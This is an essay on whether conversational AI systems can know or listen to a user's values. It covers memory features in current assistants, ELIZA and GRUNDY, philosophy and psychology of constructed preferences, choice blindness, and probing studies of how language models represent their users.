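# Whether Conversational Systems Can Know a User's Values, and How Knowing Differs from Listening

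## What a conversational system has to go on

A conversational system is a program that exchanges typed or spoken language with a user. Most such systems now run on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People use them for help with spreadsheets and recipes, and also with decisions about work, family and health. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) note in *AI and My Values* that users increasingly confide in chatbots for companionship, therapy and guidance, and that many assume the chatbot knows something about them.

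Whether a conversational system knows a user's values is partly a question about knowledge and partly a question about listening. Either can happen without the other, as when a doctor knows a patient's file by heart but doesn't listen to the patient, or a stranger on a train listens well while knowing almost nothing about the speaker. Philosophers who write about knowing persons, psychologists who study listening and computer scientists who test language models have all done relevant work, but no established theory connects it.

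Suppose a woman is deciding whether her father should move into a care home. He lives alone and fell in his kitchen in the spring. She talks it through with an assistant over several weeks, usually in a few messages in the evening. She writes that he has always run his own life. She asks about costs, compares two homes, complains about her brother, and mentions more than once that she promised her mother she would look after him. The assistant suggests a month's trial stay at the home nearer to her house, and she answers, "okay, that sounds sensible." Does the assistant know what matters to her, and has it listened?

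Her answer settles neither point. She may have found what she was looking for, or she may be tired and want to close the laptop.

Her messages mix together some things that are worth separating. A *value* is something a person considers important across situations and uses to guide choices. This follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition, quoted by Yun and colleagues, of values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance". The woman may value independence and keeping her word. If she does, both should show elsewhere too, such as in how she raises her children or why she left a job.

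A *preference* is what a person picks or ranks higher among particular options. She prefers the nearer home to the larger one with the garden. She could want to visit every day, or she could just hate driving, so the preference alone does not reveal the value behind it. A *belief* is something she takes to be true, such as that her father can no longer manage the stairs, which a physiotherapist might dispute. Her *perspective* is how the whole matter looks to her, including any false beliefs. She sees the move as a broken promise, though her brother may see it as a safety measure that should have come a year ago. The assistant has only her words to go on, and a sentence such as "I can't leave him alone in that house" could express any of these.

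### Where the information comes from

Each time the woman sends a message, software assembles a text and passes it to the model, which computes a reply. Any accurate information about her in the reply must come from that text or from the model's training.

The text always includes the current conversation. Her messages and the assistant's replies are in the context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at once. This is the most direct evidence available because it contains her own words in order, including her hesitations, but it contains only what she chose to type. The window also resets with each session, as *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) explains, so without some further arrangement, a new chat next week would include nothing about her father or the fall.

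With stored memory, the software keeps notes outside the model and copies some of them into the context window of a later chat. The model processes these notes as more text. If a note is wrong or out of date, the model has nothing to check it against unless the software also fetches the old conversation. When a user of Google's Gemini assistant turns personalisation off mid-chat, Gemini stops using past chats and connected apps but still uses the earlier part of the same chat as context.

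The rest comes from training. A model trained on the writing of very many people has learned how adult children tend to talk about ageing parents, so it can produce a sentence about guilt even when the woman hasn't mentioned any. The sentence will often fit because she resembles other people in her position, but the same patterns mislead where she differs from them. Yun and colleagues had 20 people text a chatbot for a month and then judge an AI's account of their values. Participants objected where the account relied on archetypes or missed a cultural nuance.

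She cannot tell from the wording of a reply which source the system used. The reply "It must be hard to feel you are breaking a promise" could be based on a message from ten minutes ago, a note from three weeks ago, or how people in general feel about promises to the dead.

### What the leading products keep

As of late 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all keep notes of this kind. ChatGPT's first memory system, from 2024, saved items during a chat, mostly when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember". *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a new system, likened the old one to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else. "Dreaming" is OpenAI's name for a background process that goes through many past chats and rewrites a running synthesis of them. The process also accounts for the passage of time, so a trip to Singapore planned for July is recorded in August as a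 trip the user took.

Anthropic's older system summarised Claude's conversations afterwards and refreshed the summary every 24 hours. Claude now saves separate topics during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. On paid plans, it can also search old chats and pull matching passages into the new one, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Gemini generates "personalised insights" from the user's saved chats.

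Some of this material comes from outside the user's conversations with the assistant. ChatGPT can draw on uploaded files and on connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. With the user's agreement, Gemini can use Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube, and Google promises "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". The woman's assistant might therefore have her brother's angry email about the care home, even though she never mentioned the email. Gemini's voice mode can draw on the same store, having gained access to memories of past chats in 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026).

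The companies differ most on sensitive matters. By default, Claude does not store topics such as the user's health, religious beliefs or politics. Users can allow it to store these, but not a few items such as immigration status and criminal history. Google tells users that when memory is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from their chats.

Suppose the woman's sense of what a daughter owes comes from her religion, and a bad back keeps her from lifting her father. Under Claude's default, the notes for the next chat could list the two homes and the dates of the trial stay but omit her religion and her bad back. Gemini's notes could include both. Claude's default protects her privacy by leaving out the kind of information that tends to show a person's values.

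Systems differ in how much of their memory a user can check. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that users can read, edit or delete everything Claude remembers, which is kept in short files sorted by topic. Gemini now has a memory summary, which Davies (2026), in *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary*, describes as a snapshot of what it remembers from conversations. OpenAI cautions that ChatGPT's summary may omit details, and that the list of sources under a reply may not show every factor that shaped it. An instruction not to mention something again reduces later references to it but leaves the original in place. In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it.

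OpenAI judges its memory system by whether it carries useful context forward, follows preferences and constraints, and stays current. The company's examples are facts and preferences: an underwater camera, a vegetarian diet and a traveller's need for strong air conditioning. A system could pass every such test without having any information about whether the woman would choose her father's safety over his independence.

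The advertising has been bolder. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, traces how the companies' language changed. In February 2024 OpenAI offered memory as a way to avoid repeating information. By April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that its Copilot assistant "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". Gaertner contrasts this with a feature that lets users carry a profile from one assistant to another. According to Google's *Make the switch*, the user asks the old assistant for a summary of her preferences and pastes it into Gemini. The text pasted in Google's demonstration includes a description of itself as "a durable synthesis". Gaertner objects that a log, unlike a friend, does not forget, misremember or check in.

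The contrast is overstated for ChatGPT, where dreaming already revises old entries. His other complaint is stronger: the system writes the synthesis, which records what it took the user to mean. If the notes on the woman contain the line "values her father's independence", the software wrote that line. She wrote that he had always run his own life, which might have expressed admiration or exasperation.

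### ELIZA and GRUNDY

Some users of ELIZA, an early program, felt understood even though it kept almost nothing about them. GRUNDY, another early program, built a detailed model of each user but could hardly converse.

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the mid-1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he meant it as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, and did not intend to invent the chatbot. Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA* that the program scans a typed sentence for keywords, splits the sentence according to a template, and recombines the pieces with a stock phrase. If a user types "It seems that you hate me", the program finds "you" and "me", keeps whatever is between them, and prints "What makes you think I hate you". It would treat any other verb the same way. When it finds no keyword, it prints an empty remark or reuses something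 it stored earlier. In the published sample, a user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA appears to have been following her story when it prints a question about whether that has to do with her boyfriend having made her come there, which she had mentioned much earlier.

Weizenbaum published these workings so that the program would no longer seem magical. His best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. The assumption helps the speaker "to maintain his sense of being heard and understood", but the speaker supplies it himself, along with the background knowledge and insight that he credits to his partner. This is a serious objection to inferring what a machine has understood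 from how a conversation feels. If the woman comes away feeling heard, that is primarily a fact about her. The objection does not show that no machine could understand, and a language model does far more with a sentence than ELIZA did.

GRUNDY, which the computer scientist Elaine Rich built in the 1970s, recommended novels as a librarian would. In *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, Rich (1979) wanted programs to treat users as individuals without interrogating them. She argued that long questioning is tedious and that psychologists had found people to be unreliable at describing themselves. So GRUNDY asked users for a few words about themselves and inferred other traits from those. Each word it recognised could activate one or more stereotypes, by which Rich meant clusters of traits that tend to go together. Many traits had a value from −5 to 5, and each prediction had a confidence rating from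 0 to 1000. Where stereotypes gave different values for a numerical trait, the program averaged them, weighted by their ratings, and lowered its confidence. For a user who called herself a feminist and an intellectual, it recorded her politics as liberal with a rating of 910. It put her piety at −3 with a rating of only 423, because the stereotypes conflicted on that trait.

In Rich's sample session, a man named John Greene types thirteen words, among them "humorous", "eccentric" and "jewish". From "jewish", GRUNDY infers liberal politics and an interest in God, and it suggests a novel about a girl who almost becomes a nun. He declines. The program then asks him about the reasons for its suggestion, starting with the least certain, and his answer to the fourth question shows that he has no interest in the relationship of man to God. It corrects the entry and suggests Thomas Pynchon's *The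 Crying of Lot 49*, which he likes the sound of. Rich (1979) reported in *Building and Exploiting User Models* that stereotypes, though imperfect, contributed significantly to useful models of GRUNDY's users.

GRUNDY could trace the mistake because it stored a justification beside every trait. Today's memory summaries can include a detail like "she promised her mother", which GRUNDY could not take in, but they record the source of an inference less completely. Rich also noticed that early inferences have more influence than later ones because they steer the questions that follow. If the woman's first message was about fees, an assistant that inferred she was worried about money could keep returning to the subject, and her replies would seem to confirm the inference. Rich named another handicap, that a computer could neither see nor hear the user, though voice assistants can now hear.

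The assistant in the care-home case has more to go on than either program had, but three questions remain. Can a system know facts about a user's values, such as that this woman cares more about her promise than about the cost? Can it know *her*, as a sister or an old friend might? Can it listen when she types her worries in the evening?

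## Whether a person's values are settled enough to be known

The assistant can know that the woman cares more about her promise than about the cost only if she does, and she may not have decided yet. She has never before had to weigh a promise to her late mother against money and her father's safety. If she is still making up her mind, more messages from her would not solve the assistant's problem, because she has no settled preference for it to learn.

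The worry makes a short argument:

1. Knowing that a person holds a value requires a fact that she holds it, and that fact must be in place before anyone asks.
2. Many values take shape only when a person puts them into words or makes a decision.
3. For those values, then, there is nothing to know until she has spoken or decided.

The argument isn't specific to machines. If it works, it also limits what the woman's brother, her oldest friend, and the woman herself could know about her values.

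### Facts that arrive with the answer

Nobody can know what isn't true. If the woman doesn't value independence, a note saying she does is wrong, however well it fits her messages. But the argument also requires the fact to exist before the question is asked, which is too strong. When a registrar asks a bride whether she takes this man as her husband, the two are not yet married, but shortly afterwards they are, and everyone in the room knows it. Similarly, the woman might decide, when asked, that her promise comes first, and a sister who heard her say so could know it from then on.

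Timing still matters. If the software wrote "puts her promise first" in its memory file the day before she decided, it was predicting what she would come to value. Even a correct prediction of that kind is not knowledge of what she already values, though the entry would have the same wording if the software had written it after she decided.

### Finding the words and making up one's mind

Several philosophers have defended the claim that people form values by speaking and deciding, though they mean rather different things by it. Charles Taylor's version begins with what he called strong evaluation, a term that *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* traces to a 1976 paper. In strong evaluation, people judge some of their wants to be worthier than others, against a background of distinctions that Taylor, as quoted in *Strong evaluations*, described as marking "categoric or unconditioned or higher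 importance or worth". The woman makes a strong evaluation if she is ashamed of having wanted to go away while her father was alone, but she only compares two things she wants if she gives up a holiday because the flights cost too much.

Taylor held that such judgements often start out half-formed and that putting them into words changes them. Suppose the woman feels heavy whenever she opens the care home's brochure. If she calls the feeling guilt, the move looks like a wrong she is about to do. If she comes to call it grief, the move looks like a loss rather than a wrong, and she may feel differently about the brochure too. But Taylor also allowed that a person can describe herself badly, which counts against the argument, because "guilt" can be the wrong word only if something was already true of her before she used it.

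The philosopher Richard Moran distinguishes two situations in which a person might say "I don't know what I want." She may have a desire that she hasn't identified, or she may not have formed one yet. She resolves the first uncertainty by discovering the desire and the second by deciding what she wants. The difference is clearest with beliefs. If someone asks her whether she thinks her father can manage alone, she thinks about the stairs and his fall in the kitchen rather than searching her mind for a belief. She settles what she believes by settling the question about him. Philosophers use the term "transparency" for answering a question about one's own mind by looking at the world. Moran extends the idea to desires and feelings, where the person asks what is worth wanting or whether there is anything to be afraid of.

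So the assistant could answer the wrong question well. The woman types that she doesn't know what she wants, and it replies with a well-supported account of what she has seemed to want over the past three weeks. If she was trying to decide, this account is at most something for her to consider, since she could agree with all of it and still have to decide.

Moran's account allows for facts about a mind before its owner pronounces on them. A man may believe that he is wholehearted about his work and be deceiving himself. But Moran points out that someone who thinks he is ambivalent is ambivalent at least to that extent, because having such thoughts is part of ambivalence. His account fits attitudes that people reason their way to, such as a view about care homes, better than values they learned as children. Few people have ever deliberated about whether promises matter, and they held that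 value long before anyone asked them about it.

Agnes Callard focuses on values that a person is still trying to acquire. Her example in *Proleptic Reasons* is someone who sets out to appreciate classical music. She senses that her appreciation is defective and wants to improve it, so she cannot be acting simply to satisfy a value she already has. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, takes up a dilemma adapted from Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from a person's old ones, she has only worked out the implications of who she already was. If it doesn't, she did not bring about the change. Callard responds by giving authority to the later self instead of the earlier one. The aspirant measures her present efforts against the person she is trying to become, whom she understands only dimly at first. Part of her reason for acting appeals to her now, but only her later self will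 fully see the rest.

This may not take a special kind of reason, since curiosity or admiration for a musical friend might be enough to get someone to a concert. But such cases are real, and they are a problem for anyone who infers values from behaviour. Suppose the woman finds her father exhausting and is trying to learn to be patient with him. Most of her messages about him would be complaints. A summary that described her as impatient would be accurate about this month but would miss what she is working towards. Callard's examples show that a person may not yet have a value, but someone could still know that she is trying to acquire it.

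In "The Conversational Self" (2022), Daniela Dover argues that when people try to understand one another by talking, they partly shape what they are trying to understand. If a friend asks the woman what she owes her father, she may think along different lines than if the friend had asked what her father would say. Dover therefore asks how open people should be to each other's influence, which she does not treat as a contamination to be avoided. *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* takes a related view. It accepts the psychological evidence that people are remarkably ignorant of themselves, but holds that they can still realise their values through conversation. Experiments have also found that a good listener can change what a speaker thinks.

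If Dover is right, an assistant that asks the woman about her values may learn accurate information about a value that its own questions helped to produce. That information could count as knowledge, but someone would still need to ask whether the questions had pressured her.

### What changes with the way of asking

Psychologists have measured how much people's stated preferences depend on the question. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets. In a typical pair, one bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other was a long shot, with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. Slovic reported in his 1995 article *The Construction of Preference* that people chose the two bets about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price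 at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88 per cent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent set a higher price on the long shot.

The reversals seem to happen because the two tasks draw attention to different things. Someone setting a price starts with the amount to be won, which is also in money, and doesn't adjust far enough for the odds. Someone choosing looks more at the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding with experiments designed around thirteen objections, including that the earlier studies were run by psychologists, who might have made people behave oddly. The reversals persisted. Other economists eventually eliminated them in market experiments where people played repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money for being inconsistent.

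If two reasonable ways of asking produce opposite rankings, it is hard to say which ranking was the person's preference before the experiment. Slovic describes three possibilities. Values might be like body temperature, which people report with some error, or like the multiplication table, which they know. Or people might construct their values as they answer. He thinks the evidence favours this third view. He and two colleagues had urged researchers who survey the public about the environment to work as "architects" and not as "archaeologists", helping people build a defensible view when they may not already have one.

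Slovic describes another experiment, about a choice closer to promises and ageing parents than bets are. Participants compared two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose between them, 67 per cent picked the one that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

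These people presumably cared about lives and public money before a researcher gave them a form, and only the rate at which they traded one for the other changed with the method. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that people construct trade-offs and weaker evidence that they construct the values being traded. In *The Construction of Preference*, a later book with the same title as the article, Lichtenstein and Slovic likewise limit the claim to what people often do. Slovic expects construction mainly when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, as in choices about careers, homes and surgery. A first encounter with care homes fits that description. The woman might pick the safer home if asked to choose, but if asked how much extra risk of a fall she would accept so that her father could keep his own kitchen, she might name a figure that implies the opposite choice.

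### Arguing for the opposite view

A Swedish experiment seems to go further, because it concerned moral opinions and many participants defended the opposite of the opinion they had just given. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, recruited 160 people in a park to fill in a survey on a clipboard. Each person rated twelve statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated statements of general principle, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The rest rated statements about current controversies, such as whether the state should monitor email to combat crime and terrorism.

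An experimenter then asked each participant to turn back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explain them. A slip of paper lightly glued to that page had by now stuck to the back of the clipboard and come away. Underneath were the same statements, except that two of the three the participant was about to read had the opposite meaning. For example, a statement that surveillance ought to be forbidden was replaced by one that it ought to be permitted, with the same rating next to it. The experimenter also restated each position to the participant ("so you do agree that...") to make sure there was no misunderstanding.

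Participants caught a little under half of the reversals, and when they did, they usually assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations. For 53 per cent of participants, all three agreed that the person had argued at least once for the opposite of their original opinion. The effect is called choice blindness.

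Indifference does not explain why people missed the reversals. The undetected ones moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so the original answers were not lukewarm. People caught more reversals of opinions they had rated strongly, but they missed 31 per cent even of those at the very ends of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions in general as strong were no better at catching reversals than anyone else.

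The effect has also appeared in other experiments. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first, in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. When the experimenter handed them the wrong photograph, they failed to notice at the time in 87 per cent of trials. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report replications across a variety of domains and note that people may come to like the substituted option more. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), participants expressed less confidence in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration, which suggests that something of the original opinion remained. None of these studies repeated the moral survey, so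 its exact percentages rest on brief encounters with one sample of Swedes.

Hall and colleagues are reluctant to say that the opinions people failed to defend were never real, since that would mean half the Swedish population has no articulated attitudes about the most visible moral issues of the day. A less drastic explanation is that people may have accepted the reversed answer because they trusted the page. A form one has filled in by hand is normally good evidence of what one answered a few minutes ago, and everyone has ticked a wrong box at some time. Trust doesn't explain how they defended the answer so fluently, but many of them may have held values on both sides. Someone who cares about privacy and about safety from attack can argue sincerely for monitoring email or against it. Her rating records how she weighed the two at that moment, and the trick reversed that weighing. The experiment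 didn't measure how she acted before that day or afterwards, so it can't show whether she would have stopped caring about either.

It does show that a person's agreement proves little when someone else tells her what she thinks. If the assistant opens a new chat with "Since your father's independence matters most to you", the woman is in much the same position as a participant reading from the altered page. She has what looks like a record of her own view, and she may accept it and give good reasons for it. Her reply would be weak evidence that the note was right, but the software might save her reasons as further confirmation.

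### What can be known before anyone speaks

The argument from unsettled values is weakest where a value has guided someone for years. A man who has been a vegetarian since his twenties, and who once left a well-paid job at a meat company, cared about animals before any researcher asked him about it. Adults who fill in value questionnaires years apart also tend to rank their values in broadly similar ways each time.

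A person can also hold a value she has never put into words. Just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it, a person can be disposed to act honestly without ever having called herself honest. If she points out the mistake whenever a shop undercharges her, her friends can know something about her that she has never said. But a person can be disposed to say something when asked without being disposed to value it. In the road-safety experiment, people were disposed to favour lives under one method and economy under the other. An observer could know both dispositions without finding an underlying ranking of the two goals. A disposition is a good candidate for a settled value when it persists after the question is reworded and also shows in what the person does.

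The possibility that a person's values will change later doesn't prevent a system from knowing them now, just as a tide table can be correct for Tuesday even though the tides will differ on Wednesday. But that knowledge can go out of date, and keeping it current is hard. Software can update a stored travel plan from the calendar alone, but a change in what someone cares about rarely happens at a clear moment, and she may not notice it herself for some time.

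### Three cases

The remaining argument applies to only some of the woman's values. Keeping her word is probably a *settled and recognised* value. She has brought up her promise several times without prompting, and if she also keeps inconvenient promises to her children and colleagues, there is a fact about what she values that she could state and others could learn by asking or watching her. The main risks are ordinary ones, such as misunderstanding her or relying on old information.

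Independence may be a value of hers that is *settled but unnoticed*. She has described her father as someone who has always run his own life, but she hasn't said that she admires this. Suppose that she left a job because her manager checked everything she did, and that she lets her teenage son make mistakes which other parents would prevent. She might never have connected these things. Somebody who knew about them all could have good grounds for suggesting to her that she values independence. She might recognise it at once. If she only said "I suppose so", her agreement would add little to the evidence from her job and her son, because people easily accept an account of their own opinions. If she denied it, her denial would be some evidence against it but not conclusive, since people can be wrong about themselves.

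The daughter hasn't settled how much of her father's safety she would give up for his independence. She also hasn't settled what her promise to "look after him" requires, because it could mean having him live with her or finding the place where he will be safest. She may value all of these things steadily and still have no answer, and she might answer differently if asked another question on another evening. For now, someone can know which considerations pull her each way and that she hasn't decided between them. If her agreement to a month's trial stay led to a note that she "prioritises safety", the note would record a decision she hasn't made.

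## Whether a system can know facts about a user's values

Suppose the assistant's memory file contains the line "values her father's independence", and that this is true of the user and was true before she opened the first chat. The assistant may still not know it. A man who calls heads and wins the toss was right about the coin, but he didn't know how it would land. Philosophers disagree about what he lacked, but most accounts of knowledge require a belief, or some state that functions like one, and require it to be true for a reason other than luck.

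The woman's friends clearly have beliefs about her, but it is less clear whether the assistant does. The line in its memory file is a stored sentence, and a diary can contain true sentences about its owner without knowing anything. If anything here has a belief about the woman, it is either the language model that processes the line or the whole system of model, memory and surrounding software.

### Whether the assistant believes anything

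Shanahan (2022) makes the sceptical case in *Talking About Large Language Models*. He imagines that Alice asks Bob, whom she has known for years, which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. She then gets the same answer from BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model. Alice might say that both of them knew. But Bob understands that a person is asking, has an idea of what she wants to find out, and could look at a map if she doubted him. The model inside BOT computes which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words is different from knowing where Burundi is, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" is different from knowing a fact about stars. He allows that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but he writes that a program like BOT "knows nothing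 about" the user, because it does not even know that a person is asking the questions.

Shanahan was writing about the systems of 2022, and he leaves open whether a more capable one could have beliefs. He thinks BOT lacks access to anything outside the text against which it could check its words. Current assistants can search the web and read a user's calendar. They can also check claims about a user's values in the conversation, because the user is there to object. If the assistant suggests that independence matters to her and she answers, "No, I'm just afraid he'll refuse to go", her answer is evidence about her values. BOT had no comparable way to check what it said about Burundi. The user's response is an imperfect check, however, since people readily accept wrong accounts of their own opinions.

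The other half of Shanahan's case, that a language model only predicts words, has drawn more criticism. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply that calling models "just next-token predictors" does not count against their having genuine cognition without further justification. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, point out that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton and is also worth a hundred dollars. A sceptic who infers "it has no beliefs" from "it predicts text" would have to show that text prediction explains everything the system does without any mention of beliefs. Cappelen and Dever think nobody has shown this for language models or for human brains.

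Cappelen and Dever defend the opposite view, that systems such as ChatGPT are complete cognitive agents with beliefs, knowledge and goals. Teachers infer what students know from their correct answers, and Cappelen and Dever see no reason to refuse the same inference when Claude correctly names the capital of Spain. They claim only that a correct answer is good evidence of knowledge, not that knowing consists entirely in giving one. They note that a man standing over a corpse with a knife may be innocent, but that this bare possibility is no reason to stop suspecting him.

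One of their premises is that people are extremely good at telling which things have minds. ELIZA is a difficult case for this premise, because some of its users believed that a short script understood them. The inference from correct answers to knowledge is also harder to apply to the woman than to Spain, because a teacher can check answers about Spain against an answer key. When the assistant tells the woman that she values her father's independence, an onlooker can see that the claim is plausible but would need other evidence about her to establish that it is correct. So even someone who accepts the whole argument, and agrees that assistants know a lot of geography, has not yet been given a reason to think that this one knows her values.

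The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which an observer interprets a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Shanahan regards this as harmless shorthand, as when someone says that her phone thinks she is in the car park. Dennett took it more seriously, arguing that if treating a system as a believer reliably predicts what it will do across many situations, then it has beliefs, and there is no deeper fact to discover.

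This gives a usable test. If the assistant believes that the woman values her father's independence, it should rate a care home lower for locking its front door at eight, and if her brother proposes taking over their father's bank account, it should mention that she may dislike the idea. It should do both without her using the word "independence" again. If it puts the word into every reply and still recommends the home with the locked door, the simpler hypothesis that it repeats phrases from its notes predicts its behaviour better.

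Researchers often attribute *credences*, or degrees of confidence, to a model to describe how strongly it believes something. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers mean this literally, and that it is plausible, though not established, that models have credences. They are more doubtful about the measurements, which come in three kinds. A researcher could ask the assistant how confident it is that the woman values independence, and it might reply "80 per cent". The researcher could ask it a hundred times what the woman values most, and it might name independence 55 times. Or the researcher could give it the statement followed by "True or False?" and read off the probability it assigns to the word "True", which might be 0.93. These figures are invented, but real ones might not agree either, and it isn't clear which of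 them, if any, would be the model's confidence.

Accurate confidence reports don't remove the doubt. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80 per cent of the statements it makes with 80 per cent confidence are true. As Keeling and Street note, scientists in the field recognise that a model could achieve this by imitating a calibrated person.

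### What models encode about their users

If replies are uncertain evidence of belief, researchers can also look inside the model. Cappelen and Dever think this is the wrong place to start, since people work out what others believe without examining their brains. But an internal state that changes with what a user says and affects many different replies would be a reasonable candidate for a belief about her.

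As a model processes a conversation, it turns the text into lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the user's age, from those numbers. TalkTuner, a dashboard from 2024, used probes to show people what a chatbot appeared to have inferred about them. Its probes predicted age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta, with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy.

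Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asked how much of that accuracy requires the model. He trained a classifier only on short runs of words from the same conversations, and it scored 92 to 98 per cent. The accuracy of every TalkTuner probe was within the margin of error of this classifier's. The conversations were role-played and generated to reveal the attribute in question. Garg concludes that the scores can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user.

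His remedy is to read each score against a *floor*, which is how well some simple source of information predicts the answer, and a *ceiling*, which is the best that anyone could do with everything the model received. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

(probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Suppose that 70 per cent of daughters who ask about care homes value their fathers' independence. A program that predicted this of every daughter would be right 70 per cent of the time without reading a message. If the full conversations make 90 per cent accuracy possible and a probe reaches 75 per cent, the probe has recovered a quarter of the accuracy that the daughters' words could add. Readers could not tell this from the 75 per cent figure alone.

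Later experiments give better, though uneven, evidence that models carry information about users. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports high precision in reading users' gender, race and class from model activations, using 2,500 constructed dialogues in which users stated these attributes. Demographics are harder to infer from conversations without such statements. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports that the language model Kimi, when asked to infer users' demographics from their chat histories, did no better than a program that always named the most common group, except on gender and English proficiency. Probes on two other models generally beat that baseline, but only in some of the later layers.

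A probe can also detect information that plays no part in the model's replies. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, therefore tried to change what a model had inferred and see whether its behaviour changed too. They gave one copy of a model a real conversation and compressed its activations into a list of 128 numbers. They fed this list into a second, identical copy, whose only text was a multiple-choice question about the user, and adjusted the compression until the second copy's answers matched those the model gave when it had the conversation. They could then edit the list. In one illustration, changing the user's inferred income from middle to low moves the model's travel suggestions towards cheaper options.

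With Llama 3.1, edits of this kind changed 78 per cent of the targeted answers about the user, compared with 13 per cent for random changes of the same size. The edits were not very precise, since they also changed answers about other attributes 37 per cent of the time on average. Holmov and colleagues also explain why many earlier probes may mislead. When they trained probes on messages that began with an explicit statement about the user, the probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages but only 0.43 on natural conversation.

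This is the most direct evidence so far that a model has something like beliefs about its user, because the state both reflects the conversation and alters the replies. It does not show that those beliefs are true, since Holmov and colleagues deliberately studied who the model takes the user to be, regardless of who she really is. The attributes were mainly demographic, with a few others such as how much the user trusts AI. *VISTA* (2026) comes closer to values by inferring a compact representation of them from a person's answers to a few survey questions. It uses this representation to steer another Llama model, with results that match or beat putting the same answers in the prompt. But a separate program builds the representation, and it is not yet known whether the method helps with concrete dilemmas. None of these experiments shows a chatbot forming, from ordinary messages, an internal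 state that means "this woman values her father's independence".

### A true guess from a stereotype

Even if the assistant has such a state, it could be right by accident. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) retells a standard example. John sees what he takes to be a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a dog, but there is a sheep elsewhere in the field, where John can't see it. His belief is true and he has a decent reason for it, yet most people deny that he knows. Philosophers call these Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, whose 1963 paper used such examples against the idea that knowledge is justified true belief.

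In the woman's version, her first message might say only that she is looking at care homes for her father. In the writing that the model learned from, daughters in this position very often want their fathers to stay independent, so the software writes "values her father's independence" in her file. She does value it, but her reasons go back to the job with the overbearing manager, which she has never mentioned to the assistant. The line is true and has some statistical support, but the software's basis for writing it is unrelated to what makes it true.

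Now suppose she has written more. She rejected one home because it locks its front door at eight, asked whether her father could keep his own kettle, and was angry with her brother for hiring a carer without asking their father. The software writes the same line because of these messages. It would have written something else if she had praised the locked door and thanked her brother.

The two files are identical, but they differ in what they would have contained if the daughter had wanted something else. Philosophers call a belief *sensitive* if the person would not hold it if it were false. The line from the stereotype fails this test because a daughter who wanted her father under constant supervision would have received the same line. A more reliable stereotype would not solve this problem. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets has excellent grounds for expecting to lose, but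 many philosophers deny that she knows before the draw that she will lose.

The assistant can reasonably start from a generalisation, just as a doctor starts with what is common at a patient's age and then examines the patient. It goes wrong when nothing it learns about the user could change its conclusion.

Language models sometimes guess a user's background from stereotypes. For *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) generated 14,000 conversations in which simulated users asked three open models for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some users mentioned only items stereotypically associated with one group. When the items were stereotypically Asian and the user had not mentioned race, a probe on Google's Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian 98.8 per cent of the time, against 7.4 per cent when the items were neutral. After one such conversation,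 the researchers asked Llama 3.1 for a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture", and it wrote one with Korean street food and K-pop. A Korean user might have felt that the model knew her, but an Irish user who had typed the same messages would have received the same story.

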